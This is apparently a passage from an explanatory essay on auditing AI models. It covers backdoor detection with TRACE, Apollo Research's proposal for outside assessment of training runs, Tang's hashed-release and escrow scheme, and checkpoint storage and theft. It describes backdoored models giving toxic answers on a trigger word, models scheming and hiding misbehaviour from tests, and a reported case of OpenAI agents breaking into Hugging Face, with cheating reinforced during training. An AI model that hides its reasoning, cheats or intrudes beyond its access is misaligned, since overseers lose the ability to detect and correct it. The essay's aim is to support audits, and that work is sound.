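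Backdoors are much harder to detect. The backdoored models gave toxic answers only when a request contained a certain word, and TRACE did worse than guessing with the original references. Adding examples of the same attack helped, but an auditor can't do that for an attack she hasn't thought of.

Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. TRACE also wouldn't detect a wider refusal gap in reader-2. The auditor might try building references from copies she has trained on fair and unfair loan decisions, but nobody has shown that this works. She would also need both sets of weights, or a developer willing to run the comparison for her.

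### Examining the whole training run

Intermediate checkpoints are also worth keeping because a model might show a dangerous tendency halfway through training and hide it by the end. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. If the final model misbehaves only when nobody can catch it, and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret, testing that model alone won't reveal the problem. Testing earlier checkpoints might, because the model may have been less careful about hiding its behavior then.

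Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify outside assessments. It proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What the outside assessor sees |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and reasoning from intermediate models |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning data, training tasks, rewards and the model's attempts |
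| Process reviews | What the developer noticed during training and how it responded |

The third level depends most on the lineage record. Suppose the developer sees a model cheating, returns to an earlier checkpoint, fixes the task and continues. This is a sensible repair, but if the developer does it 40 times and each time keeps the branch whose written reasoning looks better, it may select for models that hide bad reasoning. A record of only the successful branch would omit the discarded branches. The developer should therefore commit to each checkpoint when it saves it, before it knows which branch it will keep.

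A recent investigation shows the gap that Apollo wants to fill. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI allowed an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced it.

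Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea. It suggests that developers start by running outsiders' tests on their own checkpoints. The tests could run alongside training and needn't delay a release. Nobody yet knows how much correction during training is too much, so an early process review could describe what a developer did but might not be able to give a pass or fail.

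### Hashed releases and delayed disclosure

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a way to let the public repeat a developer's safety tests. First, every released model would have a hash in its name, and the developer would make the model's answers exactly repeatable. Second, the developer would run its published safety tests in an enclave, which would record the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. Third, the developer would place an identical copy of the model in escrow with a third party and agree in advance when to publish it, for example once public models had overtaken it in every dangerous ability the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the published model and rerun the tests.

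A hash in the name would remove the ambiguity of "reader-2", provided that the hash covers the whole serving configuration and the developer really serves the model with that hash. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to check individual answers before the weights become public.

The delay is harder to deal with. If the weights become public three years after the audit, borrowers will learn too late that the test was misleading. The prospect of discovery could still deter a developer, but only if penalties still apply by then. Someone also has to decide when public models have caught up, and a developer deciding alone could postpone the release indefinitely.

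### Storage, secrecy and theft

Hashes take far less storage than the weights they are computed from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes. Saving the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a company that trains such models. A million SHA-256 hashes fit in 32 megabytes, so a developer can keep the hash of every update but the weights of only a few checkpoints. To repeat training from a checkpoint, the developer also has to keep the optimizer's state (running totals that affect the size of each update), which often takes more space than the weights.

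A hash proves very little once its file is gone, because the auditor can't test the missing model or compare its weights with another's. A reasonable minimum would be to keep every audited version, deployed version and branch point until the next audit ends.

Even without weights, a lineage record can reveal how many experiments a developer ran and when. Outsiders could also easily guess well-known dataset names from their plain hashes, so the developer should instead publish a commitment to each field and open individual fields for the auditor.

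Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret in assessments of training runs. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, so assessors can study it on the developer's machines with strict limits on what leaves them. Other information, such as a new training method, may fit in two sentences. Technical limits can't protect it once an assessor has read it, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, as it is with financial auditors.

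The risk of theft grows with every copy of the weights. Checkpoints from before safety training may be more dangerous than the released model, because they can have similar abilities and refuse fewer requests. It is safer to keep them in the developer's encrypted storage and have the auditor's tests run on the developer's systems than to send copies to an auditor. Tang's escrow needs an extra copy, but the developer could encrypt it and divide the key among several organisations, so that a thief would have to steal both the file and enough parts of the key to decrypt it.
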